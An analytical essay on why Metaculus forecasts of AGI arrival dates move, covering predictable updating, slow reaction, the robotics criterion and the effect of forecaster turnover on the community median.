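A question about when AGI will arrive stays open only while AGI has not arrived. During that time, even the probability of arrival by a fixed date tends to fall as earlier possible dates pass, unless news of progress offsets the decline. A fall is therefore weak evidence that forecasters were too optimistic at the start.

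### Progress that forecasters already expected

A forecast made in January already accounts for what forecasters expect developers to release by December. If the models turn out as expected, forecasters have no reason to change the date, however impressive the models are. The median should move only when progress is faster or slower than they had assumed.

How much forecasters update on a development depends on how strongly they expected it. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), an essay on the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall probability is 42%. An impressive GPT-6 would raise this by 8 percentage points, and a disappointing one would lower it by 32. They can be 80% sure of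 moving up, but the expected change is zero because 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32.

The same arithmetic applies to AGI dates. When most people expect strong models, each strong model moves the date slightly earlier, while a disappointing one moves it much later. This could explain why the general AI median moved earlier around nine of the 16 release dates in 2025 but ended the year more than two years later than it started. Greenblatt's update after GPT-5 follows the same logic, because he had given real weight to very fast progress that did not happen.

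Expected progress can also move a forecast toward earlier dates. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. When they pass that point and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%, which they had thought was likely to happen.

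A long stall in AI progress would be evidence against AGI arriving by a given date. A year without a stall therefore makes AGI by that date more likely, but the fact that AGI still hasn't arrived makes it less likely. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out in 2023 and 2024.

### Did forecasters react too slowly?

From October 2021 to spring 2023, nearly every published median was earlier than the one before. If forecasters could have foreseen this run, they should have moved to the earlier dates at once. Other forecasts also moved earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts in a survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in one year for machines that outperform people at every task, and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. They take the agreement between methods as a stronger signal that AGI is closer. But the methods would also agree if all these groups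 had started out too cautious.

Carlsmith thinks many people, himself included, react too slowly. In a 2021 report he estimated a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He soon realised that he would be far more worried than that when faced with one, and more than doubled his estimate. He had also expected language models to improve quickly, but was still surprised when he first used one of the newest in 2023. If Metaculus forecasters were similar, part of the fall in their median after ChatGPT was a reaction to seeing something they had already predicted.

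His essay also gives a limit that can be used to test whether forecasts moved too slowly. A consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for an event will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Suppose their probability is 20% and has a 60% chance of reaching 40%. Those cases alone would bring the average of their future forecasts to at least 24%, which is more than the 20% they started with.

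By this standard, the largest changes on Metaculus were not very surprising. In October 2022, forecasters gave a 29% chance of general AI by 2030, and the median was 2039. In late 2026, they gave a 50% chance by April 2030. The median date was now about nine years sooner, but the probability had risen by a factor of only about 1.7. In 2022, consistent forecasters could have given up to a 58% chance that the probability would rise this much.

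The forecast for the weakly general AI question changed more sharply. In February 2021 forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2029, and by June 2022 they gave 50%. In 2021 they could have thought such a rise as likely as not. By spring 2023 the median was January 2026, and in 2021 forecasters had probably given only a 10 to 15% chance of arrival by that date. They should have thought a rise from there to 50% no more than 20 to 30% likely. The change was therefore mildly surprising, but not enough to show that they were ignoring evidence.

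Repeated swings back and forth can also be a sign of error. Another commenter under Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster should assign a probability of less than 0.5% to moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The general AI question has made one large swing since early 2025. The chance of arrival by April 2030 fell from 50% to about 33% by the end of October 2025, judging by the quartiles at the time, and was back at 50% in late 2026. By the same kind of calculation, a swing like this can have a probability of up to 50%, so it is not suspicious.

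The forecasts of 2020 were also more reasonable than they look in hindsight. One reply to Carlsmith recalls an argument from about 2018 to 2021 that growth in training compute had to end soon, and that an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. The doubling time later turned out to be closer to six to ten months, and developers were getting more from each unit of computing power than people had thought. Forecasters could not have known this in 2020, and those who learned it later had good reason to move their dates earlier.

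Another commenter disputed that predictable revisions are irrational, and pointed to research on interest rates. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines professional forecasts of US interest rates and the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth. Both sets of forecasts have long runs of errors in one direction. The budget office's growth forecasts, for example, were too low through much of the 1990s and too high in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

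Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who used every new figure correctly but did not know how the economy worked in the long run. Short-term movements told them little about the long-term trend, so even after 70 years of data they were still far from the truth. Those who started out expecting interest rates to return to normal too quickly made the same kinds of errors as real forecasters, errors that economists have often taken as a sign that forecasters waste information. Those who started with the opposite mistake overreacted, and those whose first beliefs were right did not show the pattern.

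AGI forecasters face a similar problem. Each release shows them what one model can do but little about how far current methods will go. Forecasters who underestimated this in 2020 would have revised repeatedly in the same direction, even if they interpreted each release correctly. The comparison is limited because forecasters can check interest rate predictions every quarter, but nobody can yet calculate the error in an AGI date. The simulations show that rational forecasters can revise this way, but they can't show that the people on Metaculus were rational.

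Farmer and colleagues also cite a study in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse, even though those revisions had predicted past errors. Similarly, the weakly general median on Metaculus moved later through most of 2021, and anyone who had extended that trend would have been wrong within months.

Investors may have had a similar run of surprises. Björkegren notes that bond yields fell repeatedly around releases of mostly closed models, which is consistent with AI advances continuing to surprise people in the same direction. Investors have money at stake, so if they were repeatedly surprised too, carelessness among Metaculus forecasters can't be the whole explanation. But the falls largely disappeared when he added open models.

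*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) directly tested Metaculus forecasts for slow updating and found no sign of it. The test compared how far forecasts moved with how much uncertainty they removed. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who updates correctly, movement should equal the uncertainty removed, on average. A single jump from 50% to 100% has a movement of 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. A sluggish forecaster who gets there in ten equal steps has a movement of only 0.025, while one who first wavers between 50% and 70% has more than 0.25.

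On the 199 AI questions in the data, the average movement was 0.022 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.014. If anything, forecasts moved slightly too much, whereas slow reactions should have produced less movement than reduction in uncertainty. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test is weak because each question has little data. Grilo collected the data on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, and used only the second half of each question's history up to that date.

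### The hardest criterion

Both AGI questions require one system to pass every test, so the date depends mainly on the test that takes longest. On the general AI question, that is probably assembling a model car. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system will pass the model car test by 2031 and a 95% chance that it will pass all the language tests by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.50 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If a new model then passes every language test, the chance rises only to 50%.

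On the forecast curve from February 2025, a gain of 2.5 percentage points would move the median about four months earlier. A convincing robot demonstration would move it much more. If the demonstration raised the chance of meeting the robotics criterion from 50% to 75%, the chance of meeting all the criteria would rise from 47.5% to about 71%.

The result is similar without assuming independence. If every system that could pass the robotics test would also pass the language tests, the chance of passing both would start at 50%. Learning that a system will pass the language tests by 2031 would raise it to 0.50 / 0.95, or 52.6%. The change is small in both cases because the forecaster was already 95% sure that a system would pass the language tests.

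Larger changes are reasonable if the model passes much sooner than expected, since this could mean that AI is progressing faster in general. If the forecaster also raises the chance for robotics from 50% to 65%, the joint chance rises by 17.5 points. On the February 2025 curve, that would move the median almost two and a half years earlier. Whether a great language model should move the date by months or by years therefore depends almost entirely on how much it should change the forecast for robotics.

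OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 had no visible effect on the median, but the median moved at most 15 months earlier after the o3 announcement. Both responses fit a forecast that depends on robotics. So does the finding in the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study that only the weakly general median clearly moved earlier around releases.

However, the general AI median moved about seven years earlier between October 2022 and March 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which could manipulate physical objects. It moved earlier again, by more than two years, after June 2026, amid news about mathematics and automated research.

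Some forecasters may think several tests are moderately hard, rather than one very hard. If each of the four general AI criteria has an 84% chance of being met by some date, and they are independent, the joint chance is about 50%. If a system is certain to pass one of them, the joint chance rises to about 59%. A language model would therefore matter more to these forecasters than to those who see robotics as the only real obstacle.

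Metaculus's conditional pairs could help to distinguish these views. In a conditional pair, forecasters give one probability for an event if a second event happens and another if it doesn't. According to Metaculus, both events must be yes-or-no questions, so the question would have to be whether general AI will arrive before a fixed year rather than when it will arrive. If forecasters' probability of general AI depended little on the language tests but heavily on the model car, they would be treating robotics as the obstacle.

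The weakly general question may remain unresolved because developers have little reason to attempt *Montezuma's Revenge*. If so, each year without an attempt is evidence that nobody will try soon, which pushes the median later even if the models could already pass.

### New and abandoned forecasts

The community prediction can move even if nobody changes their mind. In a three-person example from Metaculus, the combined forecast starts at 70%, falls to 60% when the third person joins, and then to 50% when one of the first two withdraws.

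Abandoned forecasts are common on the platform. In Grilo's data from March 2023, the average AI question had about 105 forecasters and 200 predictions, fewer than two per person. Since some people update often, many others must have forecast once and never updated. These questions were meant to stay open for an average of 23 years, so a forecast left unchanged can become badly out of date.

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* says some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button that resubmits a forecast unchanged with the current date. Users can also sort questions to find their oldest forecasts. Because the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, reaffirming an old one can itself move the median.

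Suppose a question has 1,600 forecasts and the same December 2024 curve, with a median of October 2026. Fifty people whose old forecasts had almost no weight press the button. Metaculus's weighting formula now gives them nearly half of the weight. If they give only a 40% chance of arrival before October 2026, the combined chance falls from 50% to about 45%, and the median moves about six months later. Someone who saw only the graph could mistake this shift for a reaction to bad news about AI that week.

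A small difference of opinion between newcomers and earlier forecasters could explain the whole move in the median on the weakly general AI question, from October 2026 to 16 April 2027. By 5 September 2025, the question had 1,675 forecasters, 94 more than in the copy with the December quartiles. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, those 94 would have held about 70% of the weight. To move the median that far, they would have needed to give about a 48% chance of arrival before 16 April 2027, compared with 55% from the earlier forecasters.

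Neglected forecasts probably don't explain the whole gap between the calculated median and the actual one, and at least some people had probably become more optimistic. If the 94 newcomers had taken the December forecast and just removed the lapsed dates, they would have given a 40% chance of arrival by 16 April 2027. The combined chance would then have been about 44%, even with every older forecast left out of date, but it was 50%. This estimate interpolates linearly between the quartiles and assumes that the newcomers would otherwise have agreed with the December forecast.

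Growth on Metaculus does not always bring many new forecasters to the AGI questions. In 2025, Metaculus reported that its annual contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten had drawn more than 3,000 forecasters, twice as many as the year before. Over roughly the same winter, the weakly general AI question gained only 37 forecasters, so few of the contest's participants can have gone on to forecast AGI. Even 37 newcomers, though, could hold over a third of the weight in the combined forecast. Bots are unlikely to explain the medians, because Metaculus leaves them out of its combined forecasts by default.

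Turnover among forecasters can shift the median more easily on smaller questions. Andrews and Farboodi counted 344 forecasters in June 2026 on the question about the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence, compared with more than 1,900 on the general AI question. Under the weighting formula, the newest 24 or so of those 344 have half the weight, so a few dozen people may account for some of the contradictions between Metaculus's AI forecasts.

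Established forecasters can also change their dates for reasons unrelated to new AI systems, as the AI Futures Project largely did when it revised its forecasting model in December 2025. A Metaculus forecaster may move their date by years after finding a mistake in a spreadsheet or reading the resolution criteria for the first time.

Metaculus could measure the effect of turnover by recalculating the median using only people who forecast both before and after a given period. If their median moved as much as the published one, turnover was not the cause. Outsiders can make a rougher check using the separate Metaculus Prediction, which the platform produced before November 2024 and which gave more weight to people with good records. A large move in the community prediction that did not appear in the Metaculus Prediction would point to a change in who was forecasting.
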